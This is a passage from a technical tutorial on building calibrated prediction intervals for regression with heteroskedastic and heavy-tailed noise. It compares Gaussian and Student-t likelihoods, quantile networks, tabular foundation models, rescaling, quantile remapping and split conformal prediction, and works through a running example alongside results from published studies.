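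Dividing by $s$ protects the fit from outliers only if they cluster at certain inputs. In version C the corrupted points are scattered at random, and $s$ depends on $x$ alone, so a corrupted point gets the same divisor as its clean neighbours. Its pull on the mean grows in proportion to its error, without limit.

### Overfitting the mean or the variance

Another failure occurs in networks with enough parameters to pass through every training response. If the mean fits one response exactly, the second term of the loss is zero at that point and $\tfrac12\log s$ decreases without bound as $s$ shrinks to zero, so the loss has no minimum.

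Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mapped what happens when one adds penalties on the size of the weights, with strength $\lambda_m$ for the mean network and $\lambda_v$ for the variance network:

$$\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell + \lambda_m\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \lambda_v\lVert\phi\rVert^2.$$

If the penalties on the mean and the variance are both very strong, the data have no effect on the fit. If the mean has almost no penalty, it runs through the training points and the predicted variance vanishes, so the intervals miss nearly all new responses. If the mean is penalised and the variance is not, the mean goes flat and the variance output adapts to each leftover error separately. Both outputs are reasonable in a fairly narrow range of penalties between these extremes. When the penalties are weak, the fit switches abruptly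 between overfitting the mean and overfitting the variance.

The second kind is harder to notice because the intervals look wide enough on the training data. Suppose the mean is exactly right, the noise is normal, and the predicted standard deviation at each training input equals the absolute error at that point. Then every training response lies inside its 90% interval, but a new response at the same input does so with probability $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan(1.645)$, or about 65%.

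*On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss still has no lower bound if only the mean network or only the variance network is penalised. Even a flat mean can pass through a training response by chance, and the variance at that point can then collapse as before. The analysis replaces the networks with smooth functions, so its conclusions do not depend on a particular architecture. Numerical solutions show the same regimes as trained networks. The analysis also implies that a penalty of a given strength smooths more where data are sparse.

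Searching over two unbounded penalties takes a lot of computation. The paper rewrites them as two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the balance between fit and smoothness and one for the split of smoothing between mean and variance, and its theory reduces the search to a single number. The resulting models were well calibrated on standard benchmarks and on a large climate-simulation dataset. Repeated runs at the same setting still varied a lot, so a setting that worked once may not work again.

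### The cost of the wrong shape

Suppose all this has gone well and the network has found the right mean and the right variance. If the noise is not normal, the intervals are still wrong. In version B the noise is a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1 in units of $\sigma(x)$. The Gaussian likelihood is minimised at the true variance whatever the shape of the noise, so with unlimited data the network would issue intervals of $\pm 1.645\,\sigma(x)$ at the 90% level. The closed form from the previous section gives their true coverage:

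| Stated level | Normal interval, in units of $\sigma(x)$ | Actual coverage | Interval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ±1.645 | 93.5% | ±1.36 |
| 99% | ±2.58 | 97.9% | ±3.37 |
| 99.9% | ±3.29 | 98.9% | ±7.46 |

The 90% intervals are about a fifth too wide, but the 99.9% intervals are less than half as wide as they should be, and about 11 responses in 1,000 fall outside them instead of 1. Someone who tested only the 90% intervals would think the model tends to make its intervals too wide.

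The variance estimate is also uncertain with finite data, and it converges slowly because this noise has an infinite fourth moment. In a sample of 1,000 points, a single error of $10\,\sigma(x)$ adds 0.1 to the estimated variance of the standardized noise, which should be 1. About a third of such samples contain an error at least that large.

### The Student-t likelihood

We can replace the normal density with that of a Student-t, which has a location $m$, a scale $s$ (now in the units of the response, like a standard deviation) and degrees of freedom $\nu$. Leaving out a term that depends only on $\nu$, each point contributes

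$$\ell_t = \log s + \frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{(y-m)^2}{\nu s^2}\right).$$

When $\nu$ is large, the second term is close to $(y-m)^2/(2s^2)$ and we are back at the Gaussian loss. For small $\nu$, the loss grows only with the logarithm of a large error. The gradient for the mean is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial m} = -\frac{(\nu+1)\,r}{\nu s^2 + r^2}, \qquad r = y-m.$$

For small errors this is nearly proportional to $r$. It peaks at $r = \sqrt{\nu}\,s$, where its size is $(\nu+1)/(2\sqrt{\nu}\,s)$, and then it shrinks towards zero. For $\nu = 3$ and $s = 1$:

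| Error | Pull under the normal likelihood | Pull under the Student-t likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.04 |

If 24 clean readings at $x = 4$ average 14, with $\sigma = 2$, adding one reading that is 20 too high moves the ordinary average by 0.8. With $\nu = 3$ and the scale held at 2, the Student-t estimate moves by about 0.04. If the bad reading is 200 too high, the average moves by 8 and the Student-t estimate hardly moves.

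The limit applies only to a point's pull on the prediction at its own input. How much the point moves the network's weights also depends on how strongly the weights affect that prediction. For a straight line this effect grows with $x$, so a mistyped input can still distort the fit. The Student-t likelihood also does not prevent overfitting, because $\log s$ can fall without limit if the mean fits a response exactly, as in the Gaussian case.

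Pourkamali-Anaraki builds a network, the TDistNN, that outputs all three parameters. It uses an exponential to keep the scale positive, and it keeps $\nu$ above 1 so that the mean exists. Anyone who codes the gradients by hand should know that the paper's formula for the scale has a misprint. The correct form is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial s} = \frac1s - \frac{(\nu+1)\,r^2}{s\,(\nu s^2+r^2)},$$

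and the printed version is missing one power of the scale in the denominator of the second term. Software that differentiates the loss automatically avoids the problem.

The tail parameter $\nu$ is hard to learn. In 1,000 points from version B, only about three errors exceed $5\,\sigma(x)$, and a network that predicts a separate $\nu$ for every input has to learn how $\nu$ varies over the whole range of $x$ from so little information. Some researchers fix $\nu$ instead.

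*Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) limits the influence of outliers by multiplying each point's gradient by a power of the density that the model gives its response, so a very improbable response counts for very little. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in $\beta$-NLL.) The paper proves that a single outlier has bounded influence on both the weights and the predictions. Such a loss is meant to estimate the clean distribution, whereas a Student-t with a fitted $\nu$ includes outliers in its tail, so its intervals are meant to cover all responses at the stated rate.

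### Tests of Student-t networks

Pourkamali-Anaraki's synthetic test is version C, and all networks have one hidden layer of 16 units. In the run reported in detail, the normal and Student-t networks each covered 95% of the test responses, with average interval widths of 6.36 and 5.20. A pair of quantile networks, described below, covered 90% with narrower intervals. The fourth method, Monte Carlo dropout, covered only 78%. It switches off random units at prediction time and takes quantiles of the resulting outputs, so its intervals reflect uncertainty about the average response but not the noise.

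The ideal intervals here have an average width of 4.87. Intervals from a normal distribution with exactly the right variance would average 5.67 and cover 93.2%. The normal network's intervals were wider still, so the wrong distribution shape accounts for only part of their excess width.

Pourkamali-Anaraki then trained each method 20 times with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units. The normal networks had higher coverage than the Student-t networks, but their intervals were much wider. The quantile networks had adequate median coverage, but at every size some runs fell below 90%. Dropout missed the coverage target in all 20 runs. With 32 units, the Student-t and quantile networks both had a median width of about 5, and the lowest coverage of any Student-t run was 92%. A coverage figure from 100 test points has a standard error of about three points, so the small differences in coverage here mean little.

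On real data, the gap in interval width between normal and Student-t networks looks very large. For concrete strengths, which span about 80 units, the median width was 147 for the normal network and 22 for the Student-t network, each with 16 hidden units. For 10,000 students' performance scores, which lie between 10 and 100, one-layer normal networks gave average widths of 185 to 199, while Student-t networks gave about 6.7 with 90% coverage.

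Heavy tails cannot explain a width of 198. That width corresponds to a standard deviation of 60, and scores between 10 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation above 45. The network predicted a larger variance than the scores had, which suggests that training failed in the way Seitzer and colleagues described. With three layers of 32 units, the normal network's width fell to 8.98. The comparison still favours the Student-t as a method that works without tuning, but it overstates how much the shape of the noise matters. It did not include $\beta$-NLL.

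Narrow intervals also sometimes had too little coverage. On an energy-efficiency dataset, the Student-t networks had median coverage between 88% and 90%. The quantile networks' coverage dropped from 90% with 8 units to 85% with 32.

Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, asked whether the assumed distribution should match the noise. They used Bayesian neural networks, which hold a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. They ran each network several times with sampled weights and used the mean and standard deviation of the outputs to set the parameters of the likelihood. They compared normal, skew-normal and Student-t likelihoods, with $\nu$ fixed at 5 for the Student-t, and ran each configuration with 30 random seeds. The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far the predicted distribution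 lies from the observed response, so lower is better.

In the first test, the data were $y = x^3$ plus normal, skewed or Student-t noise with standard deviation 3. The skew-normal likelihood was never best. With 300 points and normal noise, the normal likelihood had the best CRPS for three of four network shapes. With 3,000 or 30,000 points, it was never significantly best on CRPS or squared error, even when the noise was normal.

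A harder test with 20 inputs and five outputs had more exceptions. With 10,000 points and low Student-t noise, the normal likelihood had the better CRPS for three of the four network shapes. With strongly skewed log-normal noise, the Student-t usually had the better CRPS, but the normal likelihood often had lower squared error. Hsia and colleagues attribute the Student-t's higher squared error to the long tail pulling its location towards it, but the gradients above suggest the opposite. The Student-t gives distant responses less weight, so its location settles nearer the bulk of the data, while the normal likelihood fits the mean, which minimises squared error.

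On two real datasets, one from a power plant and one on German electricity demand, the Student-t likelihood had significantly better CRPS in 17 of 18 configurations. Calibration plots looked about the same for all three likelihoods, so the improvement was mostly in the accuracy and sharpness of the predictions. These results give little evidence about whether a 90% interval covers 90% of outcomes.

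The paper reports a CRPS of 4.54 for $\nu = 2$ and 0.14 for $\nu = 5$, but this does not show that heavier tails are harmful. The method sets the scale to $\hat\sigma\sqrt{(\nu-2)/\nu}$ so that the variances match. A Student-t with $\nu = 2$ has infinite variance, and the formula returns zero, so only a safety constant of 0.00001 remained as the scale.

### Quantile regression and the pinball loss

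Quantile regression drops the assumption about shape and estimates the ends of the interval directly. For a 90% interval, one network estimates the 5% quantile of the response at each input and another the 95% quantile. The pinball loss for a quantile estimate $q$ at level $\tau$ is

$$\rho_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

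A small increase in $q$ lowers the loss of each response above it at rate $\tau$ and raises the loss of each response below it at rate $1-\tau$. The two effects balance when a share $\tau$ of the responses lies below $q$. With 1,000 responses at one input and $\tau = 0.95$, they balance with 50 responses above $q$ and 950 below, since $50 \times 0.95 = 950 \times 0.05$.

The size of an error does not affect this balance. Suppose a response moves from 3 to 300 while the estimated quantile is 1.6. The loss rises by the same amount, $0.95 \times 297 \approx 282$, for every candidate $q$ below 3, so the minimum at 1.6 does not move. Because the loss is convex in $q$, no better minimum can appear elsewhere, and the estimate stays the same. The same argument holds exactly for a linear quantile model. For a neural network, the gradients are identical as long as the estimate stays below the original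 response throughout training.

Responses that cross the quantile do change the fit. Suppose we replace 4% of standard normal responses with very large positive ones. These outliers take up 4 of the 5 percentage points above the 95% quantile, which leaves only 1% for clean responses, so the estimate moves from 1.645 to 2.31. With 6% outliers, the estimate falls among the outliers and can be arbitrarily large.

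A quantile network flexible enough to pass through every training response can reach zero training loss by setting both quantiles equal to the response, which gives an interval of zero width. That may be why the larger networks lost coverage on the energy data. High coverage levels are also difficult because few responses lie far enough in the tails. The upper end of a 99.9% interval is the 99.95% quantile, which an average of 0.5 out of 1,000 responses exceed. A parametric shape is useful at these levels if it is roughly right. At moderate levels, quantile networks are a good starting point, and conformalized quantile regression uses held-out data to correct their coverage.

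### Pretrained tabular models

TabPFN and TabICL are transformers pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, they output a predictive distribution for each unlabelled row without further training. TabPFN outputs a histogram over possible responses and TabICL outputs a set of quantiles, so neither assumes a fixed shape such as the normal distribution. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), some comparable models, such as Mitra, at first predicted only a single number for each row.

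TabPFN's pretraining minimises the same kind of loss as before, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true response, but averaged over all the synthetic tables. The best possible output is an average of the response distributions that are plausible given the labelled rows. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, point out that this average combines noise with uncertainty about the true distribution, and that the two cannot be separated using the output alone. A prediction interval must account for both, so combining them does no harm here. How well the model handles heavy tails or outliers depends on what its designers put into the synthetic tables.

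*Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (Izbicki and Rodrigues, 2026) compared three pretrained models with networks, tree ensembles and parametric regressions tuned to each of 39 real datasets. With 1,000 training rows, a pretrained model estimated the response density best on 36 of the 39. The TabPFN variants were among the best calibrated models with 50 rows but ranked in the middle with 5,000 or more, and the coverage of their 90% intervals followed a similar trend. At those larger sizes, the best calibrated model was usually a mixture density network, which outputs several normal distributions and is trained on each dataset. At 50 rows, the best competitor to the two TabPFN variants was a linear model with Student-t errors.

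The models may also produce intervals that are too wide when there is little noise. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes, a classical method that puts a probability distribution over smooth functions. On a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, they used 400 training points and noise equal to 0.5% of the response's standard deviation. A 95% interval would need to be 0.020 standard deviations wide to cover the noise alone. The Gaussian process's intervals were 0.026 wide and TabPFN's were 0.082. With ten times the noise, the ideal width was 0.196, and the Gaussian process gave 0.212 and TabPFN 0.224. On a buckling problem with only 40 points, the Gaussian process's intervals were far too narrow, and TabPFN's were wide enough to contain nearly every value.

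Johnson and colleagues repeated the simulations using Student-t noise with 4 degrees of freedom and found the same general pattern. From this we know how the two methods compare under heavy tails, but not whether the 95% intervals had 95% coverage.

Outliers among the labelled rows have a clearer effect. In *Depth Completion as In-Context Tabular Regression*, Anudeep (2026) treated each pixel of an image as a table row and used a pretrained tabular model to predict its distance from the camera, with a few hundred measured pixels as labels. A wrong measurement among the labels widens the predicted distribution for nearby pixels and pulls its mean towards the wrong value. Anudeep therefore predicts the median, which is no less accurate than the mean when the measurements are clean and is much less affected by wrong ones. The extra width is correct if the interval is meant to cover all measurements.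 If a fifth of the labels are grossly wrong, with errors on both sides, an interval that contains 90% of all measurements must contain practically every clean one. But the interval is wider than necessary for a user who wants the true distance.

On 81 regression datasets, *TabReliBench* (2026) found that TabPFN v3.5's intervals contain the true value more often than v3's, both overall and in the worst-covered slice of the input space, but are slightly wider. A well-tuned conventional network produced intervals as narrow as those of the pretrained models but generally fell further below the stated coverage. Quantile versions of XGBoost, a popular tree-ensemble method, were worse still, with wide intervals that missed too often.

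*Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests TabPFN on nine simulated problems. The shortest sets that held 95% of the model's predicted probability contained 88.2% to 94.5% of responses. Four conformal methods, which use held-out data to adjust the width of the same model's predictions, produced sets that contained 94.6% to 95.6% of responses but were longer on every problem.

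## Calibrating on held-out data

The conformal methods in that comparison needed only the fitted model's outputs, so the same adjustment can be applied to any of the models above. However, the $n$ observations in the calibration set can't be used for training.

### Rescaling the predicted standard deviations

A network that overfits its training responses predicts standard deviations that are too small for new data. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, proposed multiplying every predicted standard deviation by the same number.

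The procedure takes a model that outputs a mean $m(x)$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma(x)$, and computes the z-score $z_i = (y_i - m(x_i))/\hat\sigma(x_i)$ of each calibration point. The factor is the root mean squared z-score,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n z_i^2},$$

and the new 90% interval is $m(x) \pm 1.645\,s\,\hat\sigma(x)$. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, derive this from the Gaussian likelihood. If we replace $\hat\sigma$ by $s\hat\sigma$ and drop the terms without $s$, the loss is

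$$n \log s + \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i^2,$$

whose derivative is zero when $s^2$ equals the mean of the squared z-scores.

The procedure assumes that $\hat\sigma(x)$ is correct up to a constant factor and that the noise is normal, since otherwise the multiplier 1.645 is wrong.

Laves and colleagues tested this rescaling on four medical imaging tasks with three network architectures each. The twelve scaling factors ranged from 1.26 to 3.98. Before rescaling, the 90% intervals from one network that estimated children's ages from hand scans contained only about half of the true ages. After rescaling, the 99% intervals contained about 99% of the test values in every case, but some intervals at lower levels were too wide. Errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution would produce this pattern. Laves and colleagues also suspect that the normal assumption contributed, along with small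 calibration sets.

### Remapping predicted quantiles

A single factor cannot change the shape of a predicted distribution. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, proposed a method that can. It takes a model that outputs a whole distribution function $F_x$, where $F_x(y)$ is the predicted probability that the response at $x$ is at most $y$. The steps are:

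1. For each calibration point, compute $p_i = F_{x_i}(y_i)$, the predicted level at which the response actually fell.
2. For each level $p$, find the share of calibration points with $p_i \le p$.
3. Fit an increasing curve $R$ to these shares. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, a least-squares fit that is never allowed to decrease.

The output is the corrected distribution $R(F_x(y))$. Suppose only 80 of 100 calibration responses lie below the model's 95% quantile. That quantile then becomes the 80% quantile of the corrected distribution, and the new 95% quantile lies further out. The endpoints of a 90% interval are the model's quantiles at the two levels that $R$ maps to 5% and 95%.

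The method assumes that the calibration points and future points are independent draws from the same distribution, and that there are enough calibration points to estimate the curve. Kuleshov and colleagues tested it on eight datasets with 194 to 8,192 rows, using a score that adds up the squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. Remapping lowered this score for a Bayesian neural network on all eight datasets and for a Bayesian linear regression on six.

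Levi and colleagues object that a forecast can be perfectly calibrated in this sense even if its widths are unrelated to the noise. In their example, the responses are standard normal. The forecast is a Cauchy distribution (a Student-t with one degree of freedom) centred at zero with scale $|z|$, where $z$ is a standard normal draw independent of the data. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution, so the response falls below the forecast's $p$ quantile with probability $p$ at every level. But the 90% interval is $\pm 6.31|z|$. Its average width is 10.1, although 3.29 is enough for 90% coverage, and it covers only 47% of responses when $|z| = 0.1$. Remapping would leave the forecast unchanged, and a single scaling factor could not repair it because the widths vary at random.

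A flexible curve can also overfit a small calibration set. Laves and colleagues compared rescaling with using a small neural network as $R$. On their smallest dataset, with 600 calibration images, the network matched the predicted variances to the observed errors less well than rescaling did, although its prediction intervals seemed better.

Later work changed how and when the curve is fitted. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) fits it with quantile regression, which should be harder to overfit. In a large comparison, Dheur (2025), in *Distribution-Free and Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty in Probabilistic Machine Learning*, found that corrections applied after training gave consistently better calibration than penalties added to the training loss. But these corrections usually worsened the likelihood, so Dheur built the remapping into training,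 which improved the likelihood and kept the calibration. Dheur also proved that remapping is closely related to conformal prediction and shares its finite-sample guarantee.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction needs no predicted distribution. It works with any model, including one that outputs a single number, and with any score that is larger when a response fits the prediction worse. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace it to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The steps for miscoverage level $\alpha$ are:

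1. Fit the model on the training part of the data.
2. Compute the score of each of the $n$ calibration points, for example the absolute residual $|y_i - m(x_i)|$.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $q$, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up.
4. For a new input $x$, output every value of $y$ whose score is at most $q$.

With absolute residuals, the interval is $m(x) \pm q$. With 99 calibration points and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is $0.9 \times 100 = 90$. If the 90th smallest absolute residual is 2.4, every interval is the prediction plus or minus 2.4.

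For a 90% interval with nine calibration points, the threshold is the largest score. With eight, $k$ is still 9, but there is no ninth score, so the only safe interval is the whole number line. A 99% interval needs at least 99 calibration points, and a 99.9% interval needs at least 999. Rescaling can produce a 99.9% interval from 20 points, but its width depends almost entirely on the assumed shape.

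The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. Suppose the model in version A of the running example predicts zero for every input. The scores are then the absolute values of the responses, and the interval is roughly $\pm 16$. It still covers 90% of future responses, but it is nearly 32 wide, while the ideal intervals have an average width of 4.11.

### Why the coverage is at least 1 − α

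The proof assumes only that the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. A random split of a fixed table of records also satisfies it, even though the records in the two parts are not independent.

Suppose first that no two scores are equal. If we rank all $n+1$ scores, the new one is equally likely to take each rank from 1 to $n+1$. The new response lies inside its interval when its score is no larger than the $k$-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when at most $k-1$ calibration scores are smaller, which means that the new score has rank $k$ or lower. The probability is therefore $k/(n+1)$. Since $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up,

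$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 99 points the coverage is exactly 90%. With 100 points, $k$ is 91 and the coverage is $91/101$, or 90.1%. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) gives the upper bound as $1-\alpha+2/(n+2)$. This is the same result, but $n$ there also counts the training half of the data.

The $+1$ accounts for the new point. Without it, the 90% quantile of ten calibration scores would be the ninth smallest, and a new score would fall at or below that only $9/11$ of the time, or 82%. The rule above takes the tenth smallest, which gives 91%.

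If some scores are equal, the lower bound still holds, because a score that ties with the threshold counts as inside, but the upper bound can fail. For example, if a model predicts every response exactly, all scores are zero and the coverage is 100%. Clarkson and colleagues avoid this by adding a tiny random number to each score, which breaks the ties and preserves exchangeability.

The argument does not depend on the mean, variance or shape of the noise, so the guarantee holds under heavy tails, even when the variance is infinite.

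### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over inputs. In version A, a perfect model scored by absolute residuals would get a threshold near 2.43, the constant half-width that covers too much at small $x$ and too little at large $x$. Dividing each residual by a predicted standard deviation before ranking (a normalised score) can make coverage more even across inputs if the predictions are good.

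The coverage guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. A user has only one, and if its $k$th smallest score happens to be low, the intervals will be too narrow. When the scores are independent and have no ties, the true coverage given the calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$. With $n=99$ and $k=90$, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is three percentage points, so about 6% of calibration sets lead to intervals that cover less than 85% of future responses. With $n=999$ and $k=900$, the standard deviation is about one point.

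*Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) gives a general bound on the miscoverage from a single calibration set, with or without tied scores. For 99 points and $\alpha = 0.1$, the true miscoverage exceeds 22.3% for at most one set in twenty. Without ties, the beta distribution lowers this limit to 15.3%. A higher rank gives more assurance. With the 95th smallest of 99 scores instead of the 90th, about 97% of calibration sets give coverage of at least 90%, but the average coverage rises to 95% and the intervals widen.

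The guarantee applies only to new points that come from the same source as the calibration data. Suppose a hospital calibrates on 99 readings from five patients and then issues intervals for a sixth. Readings from the same patient resemble each other, so the new reading is not exchangeable with the calibration readings and the 90% coverage need not hold. The same problem arises when the calibration data were collected before a sensor was replaced. Clarkson and colleagues point out that if some of the calibration data are corrupted, the guarantee holds for future draws from the same contaminated mixture, but not necessarily for clean responses alone.

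### Rescaling and ranking on data with outliers

Suppose the forecaster in version C, where 10% of the points are corrupted, knows the mean and $\sigma(x)$ exactly, treats the noise as normal and has a large calibration set that includes the outliers. The z-scores of the clean points have mean square 1 and those of the corrupted points have mean square 10, so the overall mean square is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9.$$

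The rescaling factor is $\sqrt{1.9} \approx 1.38$, which makes the 90% interval $\pm 2.27\,\sigma(x)$. A conformal threshold on the absolute z-scores tends to their 90% quantile, 1.95, so the conformal interval tends to $\pm 1.95\,\sigma(x)$. Remapping gives the same interval, because its curve maps the model's 2.6% and 97.4% quantiles, which lie at $\pm 1.95\,\sigma(x)$, to 5% and 95%.

| Interval | 90%: half-width, in units of $\sigma(x)$ | 90%: clean coverage | 90%: coverage of all responses | 99%: half-width, in units of $\sigma(x)$ | 99%: coverage of all responses |
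|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 2.27 | 97.7% | 93.2% | 3.55 | 97.3% |
| Conformal or remapped | 1.95 | 94.9% | 90.0% | 5.20 | 99.0% |
| Ideal for clean responses | 1.645 | 90.0% | 85.0% | 2.58 | 94.9% |

The rescaled 90% interval is too wide, covering more than 90% of all responses and far more than 90% of the clean ones. The rescaled 99% interval is too narrow, and more than 2% of all responses fall outside it instead of 1%. Both errors occur because a few points cause the extra variance, but the normal shape spreads it over the whole distribution. Coverage of all responses is about right near the 96% level, so a check at 95% would make rescaling look almost perfect.

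The conformal interval has the right width at both the 90% and 99% levels if the aim is to cover all responses. For covering only clean responses, it is 19% too wide at the 90% level and twice as wide as necessary at 99%.

Remapping loses numerical precision at 99%. The required endpoint lies $5.2\,\sigma(x)$ from the mean, where the normal distribution function is 0.9999999. Single precision can hardly distinguish that value from 1, so it is better to rank the z-scores directly.

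A single outlier in a small calibration set can widen the rescaled interval much more than the conformal one. Suppose 98 of 99 z-scores have mean square 1 and the last one is 20. The rescaling factor rises from 1 to 2.24, which increases the half-width from $1.645\,\sigma(x)$ to $3.69\,\sigma(x)$. Replacing one score with a huge one moves the conformal threshold up by at most one place in the ranking, whether the new score is 20 or 20,000.

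Rescaling is more precise when the noise is normal, because it uses the sizes of all the errors and not just their ranks. With 999 calibration points in version A, its half-width varies by about $0.04\,\sigma(x)$ from one calibration set to another, compared with $0.05\,\sigma(x)$ for the conformal threshold. In version C, the variation is $0.10\,\sigma(x)$ for rescaling and $0.07\,\sigma(x)$ for the conformal threshold. Ranking is the safer default, and it loses little precision under normal noise.

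### Four classes of methods, before and after calibration

Real models have errors in the mean and in $\sigma(x)$ as well. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, compared the main ways of producing intervals on ten datasets with 135 to 52,397 rows. They sorted the methods into four classes: Bayesian methods, ensembles, methods trained to output an interval directly, and conformal prediction. (*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) keeps these and adds generative models as a fifth.)

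The experiments targeted 90% coverage and used 50 random splits, each with 20% of the data for testing. The uncalibrated models trained on all the remaining data. The calibrated versions trained on half of it and used the other half for conformal calibration. The table gives the lowest and highest average coverage across the datasets. The study did not measure conditional coverage.

| Class | Method | Before calibration | After calibration |
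|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Gaussian process (eight datasets) | 78.2–92.8% | 85.9–90.2% |
| Bayesian | Approximate Gaussian process | 89.1–97.9% | 89.2–90.4% |
| Ensemble | Dropout network | 30.9–96.2% | 89.7–91.3% |
| Ensemble | Dropout network with predicted variance | 86.5–100% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Ensemble | Several networks with predicted variance | 88.4–99.5% | 89.3–90.9% |
| Direct | Quantile network | 80.7–99.7% | 89.9–90.4% |
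| Conformal | Neural network | | 89.9–90.6% |
| Conformal | Random forest | | 89.0–91.0% |

Almost all the calibrated results are within chance variation of 90%. The exception is the Gaussian process on data from a ship's propulsion system, which averaged 85.9%. The theorem rules out a shortfall that large over 50 splits, so some step probably violated its assumptions, for instance by letting the calibration data influence the fit.

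Calibration widened some intervals and narrowed others. On school test results, it raised the dropout network's coverage from 30.9% to 90.5% and its interval width, in units of the response's standard deviation, from 0.75 to 3.10. An interval that uses no inputs and runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile of the test scores would be 3.24 wide. The model had therefore learned very little, which was not apparent from its narrow intervals before calibration. On the ship data, calibration lowered the quantile network's coverage from 99.7% to 90.0% and its interval width from 0.54 to 0.37.

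Two datasets of comment counts were extremely skewed, with kurtoses of 301 and 235. On these, both ensembles that predicted a variance gave intervals about a hundred times wider than the other methods did. After conformal calibration they covered 90% of responses, but their intervals were still far too wide. The correction that Dewolf and colleagues describe for existing intervals moves both ends in or out by the same constant at every input, so it cannot fix intervals that are far too wide at some inputs and reasonable at others. The calibrated quantile network also covered 90% on these datasets, with intervals less than 0.3 wide.

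Holding data back also made some intervals wider. On a robotics dataset, the quantile network's coverage was already 90.8% without calibration. Holding out half the training data made its predictions worse and raised its average interval width from 0.86 to 1.08. In a separate experiment, Dewolf and colleagues found that training on 75% of the data and calibrating on 25% made the intervals 7% narrower on average than an even split, without significantly changing coverage. When they calibrated on the training data itself, coverage dropped sharply for some models, because errors on training data are smaller than errors on new data.

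## Making the width follow the noise level

In version A of the running example, the ideal 90% half-width is $0.82x$, but split conformal prediction with absolute residuals gives every input the same half-width $q$. If the fitted line is exact, coverage at $x$ is $2\Phi(q/0.5x)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With a large calibration set, $q$ settles where this averages 90% over the inputs:

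$$\frac15\int_0^5\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{q}{0.5x}\right)-1\right]dx=0.9 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q\approx 2.43.$$

| $x$ | Ideal half-width | Constant half-width | Coverage with the constant width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 2.43 | above 99.99% |
| 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.43 | 95% |
| 4 | 3.29 | 2.43 | 78% |
| 5 | 4.11 | 2.43 | 67% |

The intervals are too wide below about $x = 2.95$ and too narrow above it, and on average they are 18% wider than the ideal ones. Neither more data nor a better estimate of the line would help, because the score does not account for the noise level.

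### Dividing by a predicted noise level

The most direct remedy changes the score. We fit two functions on the training part of the data, the mean $m(x)$ and an estimate $\hat\sigma(x)$ of the noise level, and calibrate as before with the normalised score

$$\frac{|y-m(x)|}{\hat\sigma(x)}.$$

If the threshold is $q$, the interval is $m(x)\pm q\,\hat\sigma(x)$. The marginal guarantee still holds, because neither $m$ nor $\hat\sigma$ depends on the calibration data. In version A, using the true noise level gives a threshold near 1.645 and therefore the ideal interval. Using $\hat\sigma(x)=x$, which is twice the true noise level everywhere, gives a threshold near 0.82 and the same interval.

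Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, worked out when this method reaches the stated coverage at every input and not just on average. It is enough that the data follow

$$y=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution at every $x$, and that the model knows $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The scores then have the same distribution at every input, so knowing $x$ gives no information about where the new score will rank. The chance that it falls within the threshold is $k/(n+1)$ everywhere. The distribution of $\varepsilon$ can have any shape, so the result also holds in version B, where the threshold tends to 1.36. In version C it holds for coverage of all responses, with a threshold of 1.95.

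Coverage stays the same at every $x$ even if the predicted noise level is wrong by a constant factor or the predicted mean is wrong by a constant multiple of the noise level. In version A, for example, a model that fits the line $2+3.1x$ is off by $0.1x$, which is always a fifth of a standard deviation. Its intervals are slightly too wide, but equally likely to contain the outcome at every $x$.

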